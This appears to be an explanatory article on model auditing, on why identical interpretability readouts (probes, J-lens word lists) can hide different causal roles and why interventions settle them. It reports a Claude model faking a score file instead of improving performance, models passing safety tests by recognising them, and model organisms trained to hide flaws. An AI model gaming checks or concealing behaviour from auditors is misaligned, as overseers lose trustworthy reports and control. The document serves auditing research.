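# Identical readouts with different causal roles as a problem for model auditing

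## Readouts, interventions and what an auditor infers from them

Alignment auditing means investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Auditors of language models rely heavily on readouts, which are measurements that leave the model's computation unchanged. A readout can be a classifier's score on the model's internal state, a list of words that a decoding tool extracts from that state, or the model's answers. This reliance is a problem because the same readout can accompany quite different computations.

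Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and asked it either to name the language or to continue the text. A decoding tool found the word "Spanish" in the model's internal state during both tasks. When the researchers overwrote "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, it named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

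The readouts were alike in the two tasks, but the causal roles were different. A state's causal role is what it does in the computation, and an auditor can study it by changing only that state and observing the effects.

### Inside a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. At each token position it keeps one long vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to. A layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a small network known as an MLP, which transforms the information at a single position. Each part adds its output to the stream:

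h_l = h_(l−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h_l is the residual stream after layer l. It equals the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers up to and including l have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

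Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information can stay there even if no later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing, which a measurement can recover even though nothing downstream depends on it.

### Readouts

Behaviour is the most familiar readout. An auditor prompts the model and records its outputs, sometimes using techniques such as prefilling, where the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. These methods change the input but do not intervene on the internal computation.

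A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. For a property with two values, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w and the number b are learned from activations with known labels, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The score depends on the activation h only through its component along w. High accuracy on new examples means the property is decodable from the activations, but a probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task with random labels, and adds that even real decodability does not imply that the model relies on the property to make predictions.

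A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is less targeted. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and breaks each activation into a combination of a few of them. A person or another language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

A lens turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary words. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix W_U to the activation h_l as though the computation stopped at layer l. This works tolerably in late layers but less well in earlier ones, because the model may organise information there in a format that W_U does not fit.

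The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the change of format. Gurnee and colleagues start from a small push to the residual stream at layer l and token position t. The push travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer stream at position t and at every later position t′. For small pushes the relation is close to linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final vector moves as coordinate j of h_l moves. They average these matrices over positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text:

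J_l = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t)

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, the lens puts that matrix in place of all the remaining layers and then applies the model's normal last steps, which are a rescaling ("norm"), the unembedding and the softmax:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

The words at the top of the list are the ones the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later, on average across contexts. The formula reduces to the logit lens when J_l is replaced with the identity matrix.

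Each row of W_U J_l is the J-lens vector of one vocabulary token, a direction in the residual stream. The J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by adding a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. In measurements by Gurnee and colleagues, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations. The lens also has a limited range, because its token lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and turn into predictions of the next token in the last few.

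The lens averages Jacobians across prompts to isolate the model's general disposition to output a word. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes that disposition with the particular use of the concept in that prompt. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the same kind of averaged matrix to study uncertainty in language models, likewise explains that the resulting direction reflects a general disposition to verbalise a word "rather than its role in a particular prompt". So the lens, by design, leaves out much of what an auditor would need to tell the two Spanish tasks apart.

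A J-lens list carries some causal information, but it does not show whether the later layers use a listed word in the present run. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the lens as a first-order causal transfer operator, a linear map from activations to expected later outputs, whereas a probe's weights record only a correlation between activations and labels. However, the causal information in J_l concerns average effects over other prompts, and multiplying the present activation by J_l changes nothing in the present run.

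### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state during a run to see what follows. In one experiment, Claude silently picks a sport and then names it. Just before the answer, the J-lens has "Soccer" at the top, and the model answers "Soccer". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, points out that this is only a correlation, because the lens might be picking up a record of a decision made elsewhere that has no effect on the answer. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, the model reported rugby, which would not have happened if the pattern were only a record.

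Researchers have five main procedures of this kind:

- Ablation removes a direction, feature or component, for example by subtracting from h its projection onto a direction w, which leaves h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.
- Patching replaces a state with the corresponding state from another run, often a run on a prompt that differs in the property of interest.
- A coordinate swap exchanges an activation's components along two concept vectors and leaves the rest of the activation as it was.
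- Clamping holds a state at its original value during another intervention, to test whether the effect passes through that state.
- Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activations, giving h + αv, in order to change behaviour.

The Spanish case used a coordinate swap. For a source word s and a target word t, the researcher puts the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and computes the coordinates of the activation h as c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Inner products with each vector would give the wrong coordinates, because the vectors for two languages are generally not orthogonal. The new activation is h + V(c′ − c), where c′ is c with its two entries exchanged. The swap leaves the component of h orthogonal to both vectors unchanged.

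Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it, and repeated the think-of-an-item experiment with each. Swapping along the remainder put the new item among the model's top five answers on 5% of trials. This small effect might have been direct, or later layers might have rebuilt the concept and written it into the J-space. To distinguish the two, they clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates to their original values. The effect fell to zero, which suggests that later layers had rebuilt the concept.

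Interventions require more compute and more access than readouts. The J-lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer, with a matrix computed once per model, so an auditor can run it over many transcripts. An intervention requires a new run of the model for every change, as well as write access to the activations, which outside auditors often lack.

### The auditor's chain of inference

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what an audit involves. It provides 56 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test auditing methods on them. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained further to keep it from confessing. An automated investigator, itself a language model, questions the target using chat and one additional tool, then submits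 ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a helper model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little. Some runs failed even though a tool had surfaced accurate evidence, because the investigator under-used it, failed to separate signal from noise, or did not form a hypothesis from it.

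The benchmark scores whether the investigator names the right behaviour at the end. An argument from an internal reading to such a verdict has several steps:

reading → internal state → use of that state → disposition

In a test from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the J-lens readout as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" appeared over the sentence in which it decided to make the edit. Gurnee and colleagues interpret "realistic" as a likely sign that the model intended to make the fake data look plausible.

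The reading here is a word near the top of a list. To infer an internal state from it, the auditor must assume that the activation carries a concept of manipulation. That assumption can fail, because the lens can only show concepts that have a single-token name, and some of its lists make no sense. To infer that the model used the concept, the auditor must also assume that later layers drew on it in producing the edit. The concept might instead have only labelled the act as it happened, while other parts of the network carried it out anyway. A disposition is a further claim about what the model tends to do in other situations, and the word alone is a poor guide to it. "Fake" appeared in the lens both when Claude Opus 4.6 was fabricating a software bug and when Claude Opus 4.5 had correctly recognised that someone was feeding it fabricated search results.

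An auditor infers a model's internal state from a readout, then infers how the model uses that state. Identical readouts are a problem for the second inference. A better probe or a cleaner lens strengthens the first and can leave the second no stronger. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives direct evidence of this gap. Among SAE features that a probe weighted heavily, ablating those that the model's output was not sensitive to flipped the output far less than ablating those that mattered to both the probe and the output. Barez and colleagues accordingly accept probing as a way to generate hypotheses or choose cases for closer study, but list evaluating alignment or safety from probing results among its inappropriate uses. Even so, audits often read a model's state without intervening on it. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to six audit scenarios and report an ablation in one.

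### Two states in one model, and two models

In one form of the problem, illustrated by the Spanish case, two states of a single model give the same readout but the model uses them differently. The likely mistake is to assume that a word's causal role in one task holds in another. An auditor who had seen the swap change the language the model named might reasonably expect it to change the language of the continuation too, but it does not. Similarly, an ablation that changes a model's behavior in a staged email scenario does not show what the same words do when the model writes code.

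In the other form, two models give the same answers on every test, and perhaps the same internal readings, but compute those answers differently. Barez and colleagues note that one model may rely on features that generalise while the other relies on brittle shortcuts. Or one may pass a safety evaluation because it is safe, and the other because it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). The mistake here is to assume that a finding tested in one model holds in another where nobody has tested it, such as when a result from a model organism is applied to a commercial product, or one from last month's version to this month's. Even within a single training run, the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same.

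Comparing two models is also harder in practice than comparing two tasks within one model, where an auditor can apply the same swap to both tasks, as in the Spanish experiment. Two models, or two checkpoints of one model, may encode the same concept along different directions, so a probe from one tends to work less well on the other. Before intervening, the auditor must work out which state in the second model corresponds to the state in the first.

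## Why one reading fits several causal structures

### A two-variable model

A model with two internal numbers is enough to show that identical readouts can have different causal roles. Let its internal state be h = (a, b), where a and b are each 0 or 1. On every natural input, a = b, so the state is either (0, 0) or (1, 1). An auditor can see the model's output y and has a probe that reads a.

Two models share this state. Model P computes y = a and model Q computes y = b. Since a = b on natural inputs, both models give the same outputs, and the probe predicts them perfectly in each. P and Q are observationally equivalent, so no readout in use can distinguish them. Testing more natural inputs does not help, because every one produces (0, 0) or (1, 1). Adding a probe for b does not help either, because its scores always match those of the probe for a.

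The auditor now intervenes on the state (1, 1) by setting a to 0 and leaving b unchanged. The state becomes (0, 1), which no natural input produces, and P outputs 0 while Q outputs 1. So a drives the output in P but has no effect on it in Q, although the probe read a with perfect accuracy in both.

There are other candidates besides P and Q. Any rule that outputs 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1) fits the auditor's observations, and two binary numbers allow four such rules.

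| Rule | Output on natural inputs | Set a to 0 at (1, 1) | Set b to 0 at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = a (model P) | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y = b (model Q) | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y = 1 only if both are 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y = 1 if either is 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting a to 0 narrows the four candidate rules to two, and setting b to 0 in a separate run identifies the correct one. In the last row, neither change alone affects the output, even though a and b together determine it. This kind of redundancy complicates real intervention tests, as discussed in a later section.

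The example depends on a and b always agreeing. A natural input with a = 0 and b = 1 would separate P from Q without any intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same point about sentiment and topic. Testing whether a model treats them separately requires cases where one changes and the other doesn't. Finding such inputs can take less work than intervening, but the auditor has to suspect that b exists, and for a real model they have no list of the quantities that happen to move together.

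The toy model can also show one state with two roles inside a single model. Let the output be

y = g·a + (1 − g)·b

where the task sets g to either 1 or 0. At (1, 1) the output is 1 in both tasks. If the auditor sets a to 0, the output becomes 1 − g, which is 0 in the task with g = 1 and still 1 in the task with g = 0. The Spanish experiment has this shape, since the same swap changed the output in one task and not in the other.

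### Three sources of ambiguity

In a transformer, the output depends on more than the vector that the auditor reads. Write it as

y = F_θ(h, c)

where h is that vector, c is everything else the later layers draw on (mainly the vectors at other token positions), and θ is the weights of the later layers. The auditor sees only a readout R(h). While R(h) stays the same, the vector, the context or the weights can differ, and each of these differences can change what an intervention does.

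Different activation vectors can produce the same readout because readouts discard information. A linear probe computes only one projection of the activation h, w·h, so adding any vector orthogonal to w leaves the score unchanged. In a residual stream with 4,000 dimensions, the activation can change in 3,999 independent directions without affecting the score, and later layers may use any of them.

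A lens looks at many directions, but its normalisation step removes the activation's overall size. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write out the J-lens score of a word w before the softmax as

score(w) = ⟨d_w, h⟩ / r(J_l h)

Here d_w is a fixed direction for the word, and r is the root-mean-square size of the transformed activation. The denominator is positive and the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Doubling the length of h doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so every score stays the same. The original and doubled activations can still affect the rest of the network differently, because later layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and an addition of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

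Keeping only the top ten words on the list loses more information. Two activations can share those ten words but differ in the words' scores and in the rest of the list. Single words are also too coarse to identify some concepts. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should infer "black hole" on the way to answering "event horizon", but the J-lens showed only "black", at rank eight. The same word could come from "black coffee". Adding the vectors for the separate words does not solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" then get the same vector.

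Better readouts reduce this kind of ambiguity. Gong and colleagues built a lens that proposes whole phrases and scores each against the activation. In one test, a model gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to two puzzles, one consistent and one containing a contradiction. The lens returned "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the other. An auditor who saw only the answers would have treated the two runs as alike. However, across five models, the version built on the J-lens ranked the right phrase in its top ten for only 36.6% of test prompts.

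Some ambiguity comes from context, and a more precise reading of h cannot remove it. The gated model has the same vector (1, 1) in both tasks, and the value of g comes from elsewhere, much as a transformer's instructions sit at other token positions. The J-lens deliberately averages over contexts. In the toy model, the derivative of y with respect to (a, b) is (1, 0) when g = 1 and (0, 1) when g = 0, so if half the prompts are of each kind, the average is (½, ½). Applied to the state (1, 1), this average gives a score of 1 in both tasks. A model that always computes y = (a + b)/2 has the same average, but in that model setting a to 0 gives y = ½ in both tasks.

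Finally, the later weights can differ, as they do between P and Q. Both models hold the same vector in the same context and differ only in the rule that turns it into an output. A later section describes some pairs of real models that give the same answers but compute them differently.

Even a perfect readout, which returned every coordinate of h without error, would not resolve the ambiguity from context and later weights. In the toy example, an auditor with this readout would know that the state is exactly (1, 1), but could not tell whether the model is P or Q. They also could not predict what setting a to 0 would do in the gated model without knowing the task.

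### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches these levels to seeing, doing and imagining, and illustrates them with a hypothetical drug. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and kills the others. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with a symptom that only resistant patients show.

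Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. This association makes the drug look helpful. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if no one were, 40% would. These are facts about interventions, and they make the drug look harmful. Counterfactuals concern particular people whose outcome is already known. For example, about 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived if they had taken it.

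A probe can mislead in the same way. Joshi and colleagues describe a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal, much as resistance affected both the prescription and survival. The probe would then be accurate even if changing the activations it reads had no effect on refusal.

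| Level | Question | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | An outside classifier can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change the refusal rate? | Changing them affects refusal in the conditions tested | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat safety training) |
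| Counterfactual | The model complied with this prompt. Which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Probe results and labels on SAE features belong to the first level. A good label predicts which texts will activate the feature, but it does not by itself show what the feature does. Ablation, patching and steering provide evidence at the second level.

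Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as asserting more than the method had established. In a typical case, a paper reports a probing result as what a model "encodes". This was a pilot study, and language models did most of the labelling. Some of the gap may also be convention, since a researcher who writes "encodes" may mean only "allows a probe to decode". But the readers of an auditor's report don't share that convention.

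More observational data would not close the gap between the first two levels. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any causal model there is another that matches all its observations but differs under some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) likewise finds that observations never determine every interventional fact without further assumptions. P and Q are a small example of this gap, and they are the kind of finite, deterministic models that *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies.

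One might blame the perfect correlation between a and b, but the problem can arise without any correlation at all. Bareinboim and colleagues give a pair of models in which X is a treatment and Y is recovery, and two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, determine everything. In one model,

X = U₁ and Y = U₂

so treatment has no effect. In the other, X is 1 exactly when the two coins match, and Y equals U₁, with one exception: Y is also 1 if X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. The exception never applies naturally, because X = 1 requires matching coins. Both models therefore produce all four combinations of X and Y equally often. If someone forces X to be 1, the exception can apply, and the chance of recovery rises from 1/2 to 3/4. In the model where treatment does nothing, it stays at 1/2. An auditor could watch either system indefinitely without seeing any sign of the dormant rule.

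The proof limits what anyone can conclude from a record of readings. This applies to an outside auditor with transcripts and probe scores, and also to an inside auditor who has the weights but never runs an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues note that a person who knows the mechanisms themselves can work out any causal fact by simulating them. A neural network's weights are such mechanisms, so an auditor with full access can in principle compute the result of any change to any activation. The auditor must still find out which activations correspond to a concept such as deception, because the weights aren't labeled.

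Counterfactual claims are more contentious. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if its layer-5 activation had been the one it has for the Colosseum. The standard procedure is to infer the unobserved factors behind the actual run, make the change, and then compute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step, so most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are claims about interventions.

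That objection seems too strict for a question about activations. If the researcher reuses the prompt and the random seed, no unobserved factor remains to infer, and a rerun with the patch shows what would have happened. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* points out that in a fully deterministic model the interventional facts determine the counterfactual ones. The objection is stronger against a claim such as "the model would have refused if it had not recognised the test", because the auditor must first decide which activations would count as not recognising the test, and patching does not determine that.

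Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot separate. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The four rules in the first table form such a class until the auditor intervenes. The auditor can know facts that hold for every rule in the class, such as the output at (1, 1). The effect of setting a to 0 differs between rules, so it is not identifiable from the readouts. Even after interventions, a class can have several members. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) describes causal structures that no experiment on the visible variables can separate.

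### An error bound for identical audit records

An auditor who cannot tell P from Q may still have to decide whether to approve the model. Suppose the deployed model will receive inputs with a = 0 and b = 1, for which an output of 1 is harmful. P is then safe and Q is harmful, but both produce the same audit record of probe scores and answers. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) uses a standard statistical argument to show how often any decision rule must fail in this situation.

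The rule receives the audit record, and possibly some random numbers of its own, and returns one of three verdicts: deploy, hold or abstain. The right verdict is "deploy" in the safe world and "hold" in the harmful one. Since the record has the same probability distribution in both worlds, the rule returns each verdict with the same probability in both. Call these probabilities p for deploy, q for hold and r for abstain. Deploying is an error in the harmful world, so the error rate there is p. Holding is an error in the safe world, so the error rate there is q. The three probabilities add up to 1, and the larger of two numbers is at least their average:

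max(p, q) ≥ (p + q)/2 = (1 − r)/2

A rule that abstains 20% of the time therefore errs at least 40% of the time in one of the two worlds. A rule that never abstains errs at least 50% of the time in one of them, and if it is also deterministic, it is always wrong in one of them. No analysis of the same record can lower these bounds, because the argument covers every rule that takes the record as its input.

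The bound applies to the error rate in the worse of the two worlds and does not predict how often auditors will be wrong overall. If only one model in a hundred were harmful, a rule that approved every model would be wrong in one case in a hundred, but in every case where the model was harmful. An auditor who fears harm more than delay can withhold approval from every model, so that all the errors occur in the safe world.

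Several assumptions have to be true for the bound to apply:

- The two worlds must produce the same distribution over everything the rule receives, including any background information.
- They must require opposite decisions.
- Any random numbers the rule uses must be independent of the record and have the same distribution in both worlds.

The argument also assumes a pair of worlds, one with a harmful model and one with a safe model, that produce the same record. Whether a particular audit faces such a pair is an empirical question.

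The difficulty persists even when the records match only approximately. If the probability of any event in the record differs by at most δ between the worlds, the chance of deploying can fall by at most δ from the safe world to the harmful one. The bound then becomes (1 − r − δ)/2, where r is now the abstention rate in the safe world. With 20% abstention and δ = 0.05, the bound is still 37.5%.

New kinds of evidence can remove the bound because they change the record. In the toy case, one intervention is enough. The auditor sets a to 0 at (1, 1), then approves the model if the output is 0 and holds it if the output is 1. This rule makes no errors in either world.

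Intervening on a model's internals helps distinguish two causal structures only if they differ inside the model. Behera and Payal describe a hospital that tests a rule granting clinicians temporary permission to export records. In the safe world, the deployment system cancels each permission before the next shift. In the harmful world, a separate program renews some of them, and a later change sends more records from a rare patient group through the sessions that stay open. The audit record contains neither configuration. Patching the activations of the AI agent that proposed the rule would not distinguish the two worlds, because the agent is the same in both.

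Data on outcomes after deployment separates these worlds. Behera and Payal built 272 simulated pairs of deployments, each pair containing one safe and one harmful deployment with identical audit records, and tested a monitor that counts harm in each patient or user group. After 1,000 attempted observations, the monitor had cleared none of the safe deployments, and after 5,000 it had classified every deployment correctly. A second set of 18 conditions varied how rare the affected group was, how close the harm rate was to the permitted limit, and how many outcomes were missing. The monitor became reliable within 20,000 observations in only four of these conditions. It also relies on harm rates staying stable and on harm not causing outcomes to go missing.

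## The same word in the lens with different uses in the computation

### One passage, four tasks

The Spanish case comes from a larger experiment that Gurnee and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used eight short passages whose language is obvious from the text but never named, and four kinds of task. In each one, the researchers exchanged the J-lens coordinates of the true language with those of another language at the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap with French, the model gave these answers:

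| Kind of task | What the model had to do | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Flexible inference | Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Flexible inference | Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Flexible inference | Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continuation | Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
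| Anomaly detection | Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the language's name appeared in the J-lens lists at similar rates in all four kinds of task. After the swap, the answers to report and inference questions followed the new language on essentially every trial, while continuation and anomaly detection hardly changed. An auditor who saw only the lists could not have predicted which tasks the swap would affect.

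Swapping the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" redirected the model's report and inference answers, so the vectors capture something the model uses. If they were simply poor, the swap should have failed on every task. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses other representations of the language to continue text and detect anomalies, the tasks where the swap failed. They call such processing "automatic", but they have no rule for predicting whether a new task will be automatic.

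However, the swap covered only the question tokens, so the model could still attend to the Spanish passage and everything computed at its positions while continuing the text. The experiment therefore shows that "Spanish" at the question tokens does not control the language of the continuation, but the same J-lens direction could still play a role at the passage tokens.

Eight passages are also a small sample. If the true rate of change were 31%, the swap would still leave all eight continuations unchanged about one time in twenty. The contrast with the report task is too large to be chance, but the data cannot establish that the swap never affects a continuation.

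### Information that enters the lens on demand

In the language experiment, the word was present in every task, but a second experiment by Gurnee and colleagues used a quantity that appears in the lens only in some tasks. They showed the model eleven passages with lines of roughly fixed width. To continue such a passage at the same width, a model has to track how many characters a line contains.

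When the model only had to continue one of these passages, it broke the line at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers asked for the character count, the model answered "46" and numbers appeared at twenty positions. A swap that mapped counts in the forties to the sixties changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never had to output one, and the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The other passages followed the same pattern.

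The swap had no effect on the line breaks, but this is weak evidence about the role of the number vectors, because exchanging the coordinates of two concepts changes almost nothing if the activation contains almost none of either. The stronger finding is that the model used the count even though the lens showed no sign of it. An auditor can therefore be wrong to assume that the model is using a word because the lens lists it, or that the model lacks information because the word for it is missing.

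The same thing happens with grammar. When the next word in a text had to be an adjective, the model continued with "unacceptable", and "adjective" did not appear in the lists. When the researchers instead asked the model which part of speech would come next, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same text.

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) found a similar effect of task demands in open-weight models. The main experiments used the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B. Every prompt contained a passage and a table pairing four languages with letters, followed by one of several questions. The name of the passage's language ranked higher in the lens when the model had to look up that language's letter than when it had to say whether the passage contained a question mark. The model was 94% accurate on both questions, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the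 result.

A word can also appear in the lens because a user asked the model to imagine something. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. "Python" rose in the J-lens readout, as it can for real Python code. They also used probes with the J-space part removed to measure four properties, including programming language and verb tense. The instruction to imagine a property moved its probe by no more than about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property moved it by three to six. The same word can therefore appear in the lens for two quite different states, and in this case a second readout distinguishes them without any intervention.

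### The J-space part of a concept and the remainder

In two kinds of task, the J-space part of a concept's representation has most of the causal effect, even though the J-space holds little of the variance in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by swapping the J-space part and the remainder separately, in the experiments introduced earlier.

For the think-of-an-item task, the researchers obtained a vector for each concept by recording the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" that concept. They subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, then approximated the result with 16 J-lens vectors. This approximation, called the J-space part, typically accounted for 6–7% of the vector's variance. The researchers rescaled the J-space part and the remainder to the same length before using them, so that neither would have a larger effect just because it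 was longer.

They ran a similar test on two-hop questions, which require an unstated intermediate step. One example asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the lens on the way to the answer "8", and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer to "6". To represent each intermediate concept without relying on the lens, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues, then subtracted the average over all concepts. The J-space part of these vectors accounted for about 10–15% of their variance.

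| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item in the top five answers | Two-hop question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for little of the variance but had a much larger effect than the remainder in both tests. A classifier trained to detect one of these concepts could still rely mostly on the remainder.

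Swapping the remainder still changed 28% of the two-hop answers. Clamping reduced this to 6%, so here too most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space. The remainder acts earlier in the chain than the J-space part.

These results come from tasks that ask a model to name something or to reason from it. Kawada and Kellis (2026) found the opposite in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, which studied what models do with an answer supplied by a tool or another source. For example, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct result is 127. Models often recognised a wrong answer when asked to check it and then used it anyway. On logic problems, they adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected.

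Kawada and Kellis used the J-lens to split the internal state that controls whether a model adopts the supplied answer. In Llama, the J-space part held none of that causal state, and they found the same separation in Qwen. When they intervened to change a model's answer, its stated verdict could change afterwards to match. So a correct verdict in the lens would not show that the verdict governs the answer, and in some cases the verdict may result from the answer.

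The role of the verdict, meaning the result of checking, also differed between models. In Llama, a direction encoding the verdict was decodable, but steering along it left the decision effectively unchanged. Steering along the corresponding direction in Gemma changed the decision.

"None" in the Llama result means none in the part that J-lens vectors can express. A lens with vectors for longer phrases might capture some of what the J-lens misses. The depth of the computation is a less likely explanation for the miss. The supplied answer reached the answer position about 80% of the way through both Llama and Qwen. J-lens lists are informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, so if the other models are similar, the lens should have worked at that depth.

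### Why an average causal effect leaves the present role open

The J-lens averages causal effects over many prompts, so a word it lists may have no effect in the run being audited.

Let G_c be the Jacobian in a particular context c, so that the lens matrix J is the average of G_c over many contexts. If u_w is the row of the unembedding matrix for the word w, then, leaving out normalisation, the lens score is

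u_w · J h

The first-order contribution of h to the score of w in the present context is instead

u_w · G_c h

The two differ by u_w · (G_c − J) h. An auditor with only the lens knows h and J but not G_c, so they cannot calculate this difference.

Suppose one unit of a direction raises a word's score by 4 in a quarter of contexts and has no effect in the rest, so its average effect is 1. The lens uses this average, so an activation with three units of the direction gets a lens score of 3 in every context, although its actual effect is 12 in a quarter of them and 0 in the rest.

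Collecting more prompts does not solve the problem, because it improves the estimate of J, while the auditor is uncertain about G_c. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, a lens averaged over ten prompts outperformed the logit lens, and using up to a thousand brought modest further gains.

A second gap would remain even if the auditor knew G_c. The lens measures how a state affects the output of a particular word, while the auditor usually cares about some other outcome. The vector for "Spanish" is defined by its tendency to make the model output "Spanish". Whether it also affects the choice of an author and whether it affects the language of a continuation are separate questions. In an audit, the outcome might be whether the model edits a file or reports an error, and a word's lens score does not measure its effect on either.

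The effect of an injected concept can depend on where the model is in its reply. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. They added the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model reported lightning at the point in its reply where it named the thought, but the injection did not make it output the word earlier. The injected vector gave the model a disposition to mention lightning, which it acted on only when it had to name the thought.

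An auditor with access to the weights could calculate the Jacobian for the specific prompt, which would address the gap between the average context and the present one. The auditor could also take the derivative of the outcome of interest instead of a word's score. Researchers already use derivatives from individual prompts to approximate the results of patching. But a derivative describes only very small changes, and it can miss redundancy like that in the toy model, where either a or b is enough.

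### The same word at different layers and positions

A word's role can also change within a single run. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. They asked it to name either the implied country or a country that the sentence was not describing. Then they ablated the J-lens vector for the implied concept, here "France", in one of two groups of layers. They used 63 items on which the model reliably succeeded at both tasks.

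Ablating the vector in later layers (75–92% of the way through the network) made the model less likely to output "France" in both tasks, so the vector there seems to represent an intention to output the word. Ablating it in earlier layers (38–54%) barely affected the model's ability to name France. But in the avoidance task, it made the model about five times as likely to name France by mistake. Suppressing another concept of the same kind by an equal amount had a much smaller effect. In the earlier layers, the model seems to use "France" to determine which word to avoid.

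The ablations suggest that "France" helps to prevent an answer in one group of layers and to produce it in the other. An auditor who saw the word in both groups might reasonably treat it as one continuous thought with one function.

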